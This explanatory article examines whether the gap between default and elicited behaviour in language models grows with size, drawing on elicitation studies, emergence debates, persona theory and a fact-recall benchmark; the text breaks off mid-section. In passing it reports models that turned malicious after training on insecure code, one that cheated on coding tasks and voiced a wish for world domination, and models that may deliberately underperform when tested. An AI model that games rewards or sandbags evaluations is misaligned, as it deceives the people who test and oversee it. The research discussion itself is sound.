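# Does the gap between latent and default behavior widen as language models scale?

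## What are latent and default behavior, and how is the gap between them measured?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that continues text. It computes from the text so far how likely each possible next word is, a sampling program picks one, and the two steps repeat until the reply is complete. A model can often produce things that no everyday request brings out, such as the solution to a problem it has just got wrong, or pages in the voice of a character nothing like the polite assistant most people know. People who judge a new model by how it ordinarily behaves need to know whether larger models have more of this hidden behavior than smaller ones. The answer depends on what "ordinarily" means, what counts as hidden, and how one measures the gap between the two.

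### One network, many outputs

Developers train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the network processes a huge amount of text from books, web pages and computer code. At each position it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since the training text contains both patterns. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, on people's judgments of which answer is better and on tasks with checkable solutions, until helpful replies become the most probable continuation. The other continuations do not necessarily disappear.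 According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects one character from the many that the network learned to write during pretraining.

A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from a few billion in small models to hundreds of billions in large ones. "Scale" on its own means this number, though it can also mean training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) notes that plots against either quantity have similar shapes, because compute grew roughly in proportion to parameters in most model families of the time. It also notes that no single quantity captures every aspect of scale.

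Even at one fixed size, a model has no single way of behaving. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the function turns the scores into probabilities, usually by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

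where the temperature $T$ is a setting. At a low temperature the token with the top score nearly always wins, and at a high one the choice spreads out. Other software may insert hidden instructions (a system prompt) ahead of the user's first message, filter the output, or connect the model to a search tool. Harding and Sharadin count all of this as background conditions, separate from the model itself. The wording of the prompt is a background condition too, and a change in it can shift every score that follows. A statement about what a model does is therefore incomplete until it names the conditions.

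### Default behavior and latent behavior

Default behavior is what a model does in response to a plain request under its usual settings. Latent behavior is what a specified method can get the model to do, whether or not the model does it by default. Such methods, collectively called elicitation, include a better prompt, more thinking before the answer, repeated sampling and light fine-tuning (a short extra round of training).

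Shigemura (2026) measured this contrast in a small experiment, *Learned but Not Expressed*, which gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios, such as time pressure or a conflict between people, and asked for either practical advice or a short story. None of the 300 outputs, 150 of which were stories, resolved the problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. When asked directly for examples of such resolutions, the three models supplied them in 80%, 83% and 87% of trials.

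The contrast is real, but the size of the gap is less certain than it looks. Shigemura alone judged the outputs, and ran the second set of trials as an informal check. In those trials he asked for a list of examples, whereas in the first set he asked for advice or a story, so part of the difference comes from the change of task. A request for a story with a miraculous ending would have been a cleaner test. Zero cases in 300 is also consistent with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean many cases in a product with millions of users.

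It is hard to find a plain request. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tried to remove nearly all content from the request. They wrote 36 openings with no topic, including "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and some bare punctuation, and had sixteen open models of 3 billion to 671 billion parameters continue from them, 16,000 times each. They also left out the chat template, the role markers and system prompt that normally surround a user's message. The model families tended toward different subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models most often produced literature (9.1%), DeepSeek's produced religious text more often than the rest (4.6%), and Qwen's often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

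Kwon and Zou's own checks suggest that this is not the models' true default. With the chat template, models often answered an opening like "Let's think step by step." with a short reply asking what the user would like to think about. In another check, fourteen models wrote metaphors about time, and nearly all of the metaphors were rivers or weavers with the template but also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows without it. The style of the opening also affected the topic. Phrases from expository articles led more often to medicine and biology, while casual openers and bare punctuation led to mathematics and programming. In the stripped-down setting, 6.8% of the outputs broke down into long repetition.

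A bare prompt is therefore one more background condition, no more neutral than the others. For an assistant in public use, the sensible default is the setup its users get, which includes the chat template, the standard system prompt and the standard settings. For many recent models, those settings include thinking before answering. A base model has no chat template, so a bare prompt is closer to neutral for it.

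Kwon and Zou's data also provide some evidence that the mix of topics models write about by default seems to change little with size. The GPT-OSS models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. A classifier that Kwon and Zou trained on the texts identified the right family 80.4% of the time but the right model only 49.6% of the time, and most of its errors were between models that differ only in size. Topic is a coarse measure of default behavior, though, because a topic label doesn't describe the quality of a text or the character of its narrator.

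The measured gap depends as much on the choice of elicitation method as on the choice of default. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing the network's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Light fine-tuning is hard to classify because a handful of examples may uncover an ability or may teach it. Repeated sampling also complicates measurement because it raises the chance of seeing a behavior without changing the model. A behavior with a 5% chance on each attempt has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of appearing at least once in twenty independent attempts.

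A prompt can also give the answer away. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The correct reply is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin use this case to argue against what they take to be the field's working definition, that a model can do something if there are any conditions under which it does it reliably. They propose instead that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they define what trying means for a machine. A claim about latent behavior should therefore state how the behavior was elicited and give some reason to think that the elicitation method did not itself supply it.

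### Capability and propensity

The gap between latent and default behavior can be in capability, as when a model fails a mathematics problem by default but solves it after longer thinking. It can also be in propensity, which is how often a model does something it is able to do. For example, a model may be able to write a phishing email but refuse by default.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference in formulas that they adapt from the theory of educational testing. For a capability, the chance of success on a task depends on the model's ability $\theta$, the task's difficulty $b$ and a steepness $a$:

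$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

More ability never hurts. A propensity such as risk aversion is different, because a model can fail from recklessness or from excessive caution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two of these curves, so that success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

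where $A$ scales the peak to 1.

They then measured four propensities in twelve models, first with no system prompt (the default) and then under seven system prompts ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other. The defaults differed widely. On a risk scale with graded levels from −3 to +3, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, or extremely risk-seeking, while one small Qwen 3 model was close to neutral at 0.11. Yet most models followed the prompts in either direction, and the correlation between the requested and measured levels was 0.9 or more in most cases. A model's default is therefore poor evidence of what a system prompt can make it do. The correlation can't measure the gap, because it shows only whether a model's behavior moves in step with the instruction, not how far it moves.

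Capability and propensity also need not change together. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do with dangerous tools under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity. Kwon and Zou similarly found that GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of their unprompted texts but were not reliably worse than other models on law benchmarks. Even if the capability gap widens with size, the propensity gap may not.

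### Three measures

Take one behavior in one model. Let $d$ be the rate at which the behavior appears by default and $e$ its rate under the best elicitation that anyone has tried. Then

$$\text{absolute gap} = e - d, \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{e - d}{e}.$$

The absolute gap is the number of percentage points that elicitation adds. The relative gap is the share of the elicited rate that is missing by default. A third measure, the breadth of the gap, counts across a fixed list of behaviors $k$:

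$$\text{breadth} = \#\{k : e_k \ge h \ \text{and}\ d_k \le l\},$$

with a high threshold $h$ of, say, 50% and a low threshold $l$ of, say, 1%. It is the number of distinct behaviors that a model shows under elicitation but hardly ever by default.

The measures can disagree about the same data. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Default | Elicited | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
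|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 50% |
| Large | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 22% |

The absolute gap doubles from the small model to the large one, while the relative gap falls by more than half. A user who learns the best way of asking gains 20 extra successes per hundred requests from the large model and 10 from the small one. Someone who sees only default behavior sees 78% of the large model's elicited rate and half of the small one's. Neither model's result counts toward breadth, because both show the behavior by default far more than 1% of the time.

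Each measure has a weakness. The relative gap is 100% whenever the default rate is zero, whether elicitation produces the behavior in 90% of attempts or in one out of a thousand. Breadth depends on who wrote the list of behaviors and where they set the thresholds. It can also grow because a large model can do more things, even if the gap has closed on every behavior it shares with a small one. Breadth and the absolute gap are more useful for estimating how much a developer might be overlooking, while the relative gap is better for judging how representative ordinary use is.

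### Ceilings and all-or-nothing scoring

No rate can exceed 100%, so a model with a default rate of 95% can have a gap of at most 5 points. A model too small to perform a task at all scores zero with or without help, so its gap is zero. These two limits alone will often make the absolute gap rise and then fall as models grow.

The capability curve above shows the effect. As another invented example, suppose elicitation always adds one unit on the horizontal axis, $a(\theta - b)$, whatever the model's size.

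| Invented model | Default | Elicited | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 60% |
| Medium | 38% | 62% | 24 points | 39% |
| Large | 88% | 95% | 7 points | 8% |

The absolute gap triples and then shrinks back, while the relative gap falls throughout, even though elicitation always helps by the same amount. We should therefore expect a falling relative gap if elicitation helps models of every size equally. The earlier pair of invented models also compares differently on this curve, where elicitation helps the small one by 0.8 units and the large one by 1.35.

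Scoring rules can distort a trend even more. The best-known case concerns emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes as staying near chance until models reach a critical scale and then rising well above it. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that a model's average prediction error per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters $N$. The probability $p$ of getting one token right then rises smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all $L$ tokens of an answer are right, and if errors are independent, the score is

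$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p^L = \left[\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^L, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With five tokens, an improvement in $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 3% to 59%. A score that counts wrong tokens instead drops steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the published jumps well.

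"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump at the largest sizes, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly as models grew. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy, which the original sets were too small to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give no partial credit.

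The same arithmetic applies to the gap between default and elicited behavior. Suppose elicitation raises the chance of a correct token by 10 points in every model, from 0.5 to 0.6 in a small one and from 0.8 to 0.9 in a large one. If a test requires five correct tokens in a row, the small model's success rate rises from 3% to 8% and the large model's from 33% to 59%. The gap per token is 10 points in both models, but the gap on the test is 5 points in the small model and 26 in the large one. All-or-nothing scoring can also hide a gap. If a still smaller model moves from 0.2 to 0.3 per token, its success rate rises from 0.03% to 0.24%, and it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions with or without elicitation.

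Some jumps remain when the metric changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that all of them disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Performance rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, under both continuous scores and plain accuracy. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, because four increasingly large models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its threshold for emergence, even though the last step looks like a jump.

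According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger when it holds across different metrics, data and prompts, and when a check of the underlying mechanism supports it. The same applies to a claim that the gap between latent and default behavior widens with scale. A trend that appears under pass-or-fail scoring but disappears under continuous scoring is weak evidence about the models.

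### Failed elicitation

The rate $e$ depends on the best elicitation tried so far, and someone may later find a better one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as possible. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory bugs on a security benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold (the surrounding program that supplies tools and organizes the work), and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first result therefore understated what the model could do by at least 66 percentage points. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term "capability overhang"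 for abilities that models have but researchers don't know about.

A failed attempt to elicit an ability is some evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger if skilled people have tried many prompts, let the model think for a long time and fine-tuned it than if one person typed one question. It is hard to say how much stronger, and the evidence is weakest where a model might deliberately underperform in a test.

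Uneven elicitation effort is the worst problem for comparisons across model sizes. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, treats its own results as lower bounds. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less for the rest. The same paper cites a forecast in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real programming tasks under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation, a gap of 29 points, or 47% of the high-elicitation score. If evaluators work hardest on the largest models, the gap will seem to widen with size even if the true gap is the same for all of them.

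Using one method for all models removes that bias but introduces another, since the method may suit some models better than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a single simple scaffold throughout and describes its results as a conservative lower bound. An evaluator can also overestimate performance by trying fifty prompts and reporting the best score on the same questions, because that score partly reflects luck. The evaluator needs to test the chosen prompt on new questions to measure how good it is.

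Published figures often lack the details needed to correct for any of this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited the academic literature on language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Without that detail, a reader often cannot tell whether a reported score is closer to $d$ or to $e$.

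## Why might the gap grow with size, and why might it shrink?

Ceiling effects, scoring rules and uneven elicitation can each create a trend in the measured gap even if nothing relevant changes inside the models. A theory about the gap is therefore useful only if it predicts something that these distortions alone would not produce.

Some theories concern how much elicitation can bring out of a model, and others concern how much of that a plain request already brings out. Write $q = d/e$ for the share of the elicited rate that appears by default. Then

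$$\text{absolute gap} = e(1-q), \qquad \text{relative gap} = 1-q.$$

The absolute gap widens if larger models have a higher $e$ and the same $q$, and narrows if they have a higher $q$ and the same $e$. Both quantities may also rise together. Suppose a small model shows a behavior 40% of the time under elicitation and 20% by default, so that $q$ is 50% and the gap is 20 points. A larger model that reaches 90% under elicitation will have a wider gap unless its default rate is at least 70%, which means a $q$ of about 78%.

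### Rare skills that small models lose

The most detailed argument for growth concerns skills that seldom come up in the training text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for a model's average error in predicting text:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves $A/N^{\alpha}$, so a small model's error levels off at a value that a large enough model can beat with finite data. This argument is only suggestive, because the formula may not hold for extreme amounts of data and we cannot tell from it what the small model is missing.

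To find out, Huang and colleagues trained small networks on 32 artificial tasks at once. Each task was a linear rule relating inputs to outputs, and all of the tasks shared a limited number of internal units (the network's width). The rarest task made up 0.25% of the examples. Each task also had many component features, some more important than others. The value of feature $j$ of task $k$ for reducing the overall error is

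$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature matters to it. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest values and drops the rest.

In an invented case with two tasks, one makes up 95% of the examples and the other 5%. Within each task, the importance of successive features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the pattern in the main experiments. Multiplied by the task's share of examples, the importance of the common task's first five features is 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while that of the rare task's best feature is 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task, and one with room for five begins to learn the rare one. If the rare task makes up only 0.25% of the examples, the network needs room for twenty features before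 it begins to learn that task.

The trained networks followed this ranking. Wider networks did better on rare tasks, and training up to ten times longer did not lower the error further.

According to Huang and colleagues, a network can learn a task from few examples if it retains what it learned from one until the next arrives. Each training batch changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. Once a wide network has mastered the common tasks, they produce little error and change the parameters only slightly, so what the network learned from a rare example survives. In a narrow network, the common tasks keep causing large changes that overwrite it, which Huang and colleagues call an "update-and-forget loop". To test this explanation, they withheld the rare task for a number of steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one enlarged batch, which kept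 the task's overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks.

They then looked for the same effect in real language models by pretraining five models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks that the text was unlikely to contain. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The tasks' frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also solved examples held out of training, so they had learned the rule as well as the examples. In the model with 20 million parameters, the push from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, with an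 average cosine similarity of 0.10. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the overlap was almost zero.

Even the largest of these models is far smaller than a frontier system, and Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test larger models or models trained for unusually long. They also regard their explanation as one of several that could be true at once. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* describes another, from a team at MIT, in which larger models benefit from how networks pack more concepts into their internal space than it has dimensions. Either mechanism would let larger models hold more. Training data also matters, because developers can get a rare skill into a smaller model by including more examples of it. Any trend with size should therefore be clearest among models trained on similar text.

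A model that learns more skills does not necessarily have more hidden ones. People rarely ask for skills that rarely appear in text, so a large model's extra skills would mostly go unused. But in these experiments the models did the task as soon as they received its two tokens, with no clever prompting. Similarly, a model might translate an obscure dialect well whenever someone asks, but almost never do so across a million ordinary conversations. There is no gap if the default rate is measured on direct requests for the dialect, but if it is measured on everyday traffic, the skill adds to breadth, and a developer who reviews only that traffic would miss it.

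The theory therefore predicts that if testers look for a fixed list of rare skills, with the same elicitation effort for every model, they will find more of those skills in larger models. Ordinary traffic should show hardly any of them at any model size. The test should use prompts rather than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can teach a small model skills it didn't learn in pretraining.

### Many characters, one assistant

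Characters may follow the same pattern as skills. An unusual narrator takes up little of the training text, so a large model has a better chance than a small one of learning to write in that voice. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but it fits an older idea. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a network trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which govern how a person moves without sharing the person's aims. A text predictor can likewise continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter, and it stops writing as that character when the text turns to something else.

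This view implies that a larger model can imitate every character a smaller one can, plus others. A weak predictor can imitate only bad chess players, while a strong predictor can also imitate good ones. If users of the larger model still meet a single assistant, the range of characters that the model can imitate but doesn't show by default has grown.

The persona selection model explains why they meet only one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe post-training as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In its simplest form the idea is Bayes' rule. For a character $c$ and a training example with request $x$ and reply $y$,

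$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 98% on a careful programmer character and 2% on a malicious one. The careful character would leave a security hole 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50%. Training on one example with such a hole raises the malicious character's weight to about 50%. If the user had asked for the hole, both characters would have written it about equally often, and the weights would hardly have moved.

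The rule fits experiments in which training on insecure code made models behave badly in unrelated conversations. Anthropic describes a similar case where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then expressed a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training fixed this. In the formula, a character's weight can fall but rarely reaches zero, so a suitable prompt can bring the character back.

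Marks and colleagues also cite everyday behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have little reason to train for either response, but both are natural if the assistant draws on human characters from the training text. Evidence from inside the networks also supports this explanation. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the internal features in a post-trained model were specific to that model.

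Tests by Marks and colleagues give mixed evidence on how much latent behavior survives post-training. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template, it continued the line as if it were part of a code file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 never continued a document that began with instructions for making anthrax, even outside a chat. In another test, the text offered a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, then broke off in the user's turn just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two about equal odds across variants of the test. Post-training had therefore changed how the model continues text outside the assistant's turns as well as within them. It is unclear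 whether post-training removed the dangerous continuations or only made them harder to elicit with this kind of prompt.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. On one view they discuss, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is a "shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. Between the two, post-training might build a simple router that switches between characters. For example, a model might have one character whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to the second character whenever the subject comes up. Neither character would be lying, but the model's knowledge of those Olympics would be latent.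 Prompts that call up other characters could uncover that knowledge. If the network is a shoggoth, though, such prompts might miss most of what it could do, in which case a measure of the gap that relied on them would be too low.

### Is the persona account already dated?

The persona selection model doesn't settle what changes with scale. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier post-training to make assistants less like their base models and more likely to develop behavior that doesn't come from any character. However, they did not notice their theory predicting behavior any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they present this only as an impression from working closely with the models.

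Critics doubt that the theory will last. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* grants that a little reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful outputs, may look like choosing among existing characters, since the model becomes more careful or more concise. But it argues that "the persona frame completely breaks" under strong reinforcement learning, because training favors whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it. The post does not specify at what point this happens.

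*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* treats the theory as roughly true for present models but incomplete. It compares the network to a market in which each trader bets on a certain kind of text. Post-training takes money from every trader who bets against the assistant, until the model "can no longer generate other kinds of text". If this is right, latent behavior shrinks because there is less left to elicit. The claim seems too strong, given how readily Claude Opus 4.6 continued a line about cats with computer code. A plausible weaker version is that other characters survive but become harder and harder to bring out.

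In an online exchange, one critic argued that the exact wording of a prompt used to make a large difference to the quality of the answer, but that reinforcement learning has largely ended this. A related argument is that training on real tasks should favor the assistant over other characters. A model playing President Kennedy will soon be given a coding problem that makes no sense for him, whereas users, files and tools all fit the role of an AI assistant. A more capable model should detect the mismatch sooner, which would make larger models harder to move away from their default.

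Another complaint is that the theory explains too much. Many honest programmers write insecure code out of haste or ignorance, so if models trained on such code had stayed well behaved, supporters could have said that the examples suggested a careless programmer instead of a malicious one. Marks answered that the code in the experiments looked deliberately bad, and that for other results the theory would have had more trouble explaining the opposite outcome. For example, a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. The complaint still has some force when the theory is applied to model size, because the theory doesn't specify how many characters a model of a given size should have. A useful test would fix the list of characters and the scoring method before anyone ran the models.

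### Why a plain request might bring out more

A plain request leaves a lot unsaid. Someone who types "fix this function" probably wants the rest of the program to keep working, and may want a short explanation too. A small model may need all of that in the prompt. A larger one has learned more about how people write and what they usually mean, so it should infer more of this without being told. A carefully written prompt would then improve its output less, and $q$ would rise.

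The argument can fail for a base model, because the most likely continuation of a text is often not the best one. If a prompt looks like the work of a careless programmer, an accurate predictor will continue it with careless code, and a larger model may do this more faithfully than a small one. Marks and colleagues similarly point out that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because such code is not always the most likely continuation. Better inference helps the user only after post-training has made a good answer the most likely one.

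Post-training could also narrow the gap more directly. Many developers think it mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, it raises $d$ and leaves $e$ about the same. The evidence that Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining text, which suggests that post-training adds little. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. When post-training teaches something new, $d$ and $e$ both rise, and the gap can widen or narrow.

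Developers want only some latent behaviors to surface. They train models to solve mathematics problems by default, which raises $q$, and to refuse to write phishing emails, which lowers it. If larger models respond better to both kinds of training, their capability gap will shrink while their propensity gap for forbidden behavior stays wide or grows.

A falling relative gap alone would not confirm that larger models infer more from a plain request, because the relative gap also falls when elicitation helps every size equally, as in the earlier example of invented small, medium and large models. A fairer test would give each model tasks that it solves about half the time by default and measure how much a more explicit request adds. If larger models infer more, the explicit request should add fewer points for them. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would compare a base model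 with the assistant made from it, at several sizes.

The table sets out what each theory predicts and what would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large models keep rare skills that small ones overwrite | Breadth across ordinary use grows with size among models trained on similar text | Equal prompting effort finds as many rare skills in small models as in large ones |
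| Pretraining teaches many characters and post-training selects one | Larger models can take on more characters from a fixed list, while the default stays the same | The number of characters stops growing with size |
| Strong reinforcement learning drains the other characters | Heavier post-training makes other characters harder to bring out, at any size | The same prompts bring them out as easily as before |
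| Larger models infer more from a plain request | At equal default success, a more explicit request adds fewer points in larger models | It adds as many points or more |
| Post-training surfaces what the base model already holds | From base model to assistant, the default rate rises toward an elicited rate that hardly moves | The elicited rate rises as much as the default rate |

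## Do larger models store more facts than they can recall?

Facts are a convenient test for these theories because a fact has one right answer and researchers can ask for it in many ways. Every model tested this way stores facts that it fails to produce when asked. This unused store grows with size among small models, then levels off. It is smaller again in the strongest models, but they still miss about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answer without thinking first.

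### Missing facts and lost ones

Suppose a model can't name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (it was Oasis). It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Both cases count as the same error in an ordinary accuracy score. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate them, built from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their pretraining text.

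One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The storage test recreates the context in which this fact would have appeared in training. The model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. These openings are typically about a hundred words long. Assistants are better at answering questions than at continuing documents, so a second version of the test follows the same opening with a question about the bassist.

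In the knowledge test, the model answers four short questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist who helped form the band, one in formal wording and one in casual wording. The two reverse questions name the bassist and ask for the band.

Each model answers every question eight times, and a grading model marks the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

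$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Vague answers and non-answers don't count. With $E_f$ for the two storage tasks about fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four questions, the definitions are

$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f.$$

Calderon and colleagues always ran the storage test with the models' thinking turned off, since a model that reasons might work out a fact it had never stored. They ran the knowledge test both with and without thinking. In all, they collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models. Here the opening of the article is the elicitation, so the share of facts stored is the elicited rate $e$, and the share that the model can also recall is the default rate $d$.

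### The gap at each size

The table gives the results as percentages of all facts, with the absolute and relative gaps calculated from them. A few differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Absolute gap with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 94% | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 76% | 28.9 |
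| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 63% | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 53% | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 51% | 28.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 31% | 19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 39.3 | 47% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 35% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 39% | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 51% | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 31.1 | 32% | 18.1 |
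| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 24.0 | 25% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 26% | 10.9 |

Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, shows the effect of size most clearly because it is the only family here whose sizes are public. The share of facts the models fail to store falls from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The absolute gap between stored and recalled facts grows from 13.5 to 40.2 percentage points by 12 billion parameters, then stays level. The relative gap shrinks with each increase in size.

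Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger size increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. In their figures, however, the share of stored facts that a model recalls rises from 6% for the 1B model to 47% for the 27B model. The absolute gap persists because larger models also store more facts. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, stored facts and recalled facts both rose by 12.6 points, so the gap did not change.

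The strongest models store nearly every fact on the list, and their absolute gaps are narrower than those of the larger Gemma models. In three of the four pairs of models from the same developer and generation, the cheaper model has the wider gap. In the fourth pair, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro have nearly equal gaps. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, so it is only an assumption that the cheaper ones are smaller. Across the whole table, the absolute gap rises, flattens at around 40 points and then falls, but the fall depends on comparing models with different training data and post-training.

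The ceiling at 100% could also produce a curve of this shape. One way to correct for this is to measure the distance between the stored share $s$ and the recalled share $r$ along the horizontal axis of the capability curve described earlier:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

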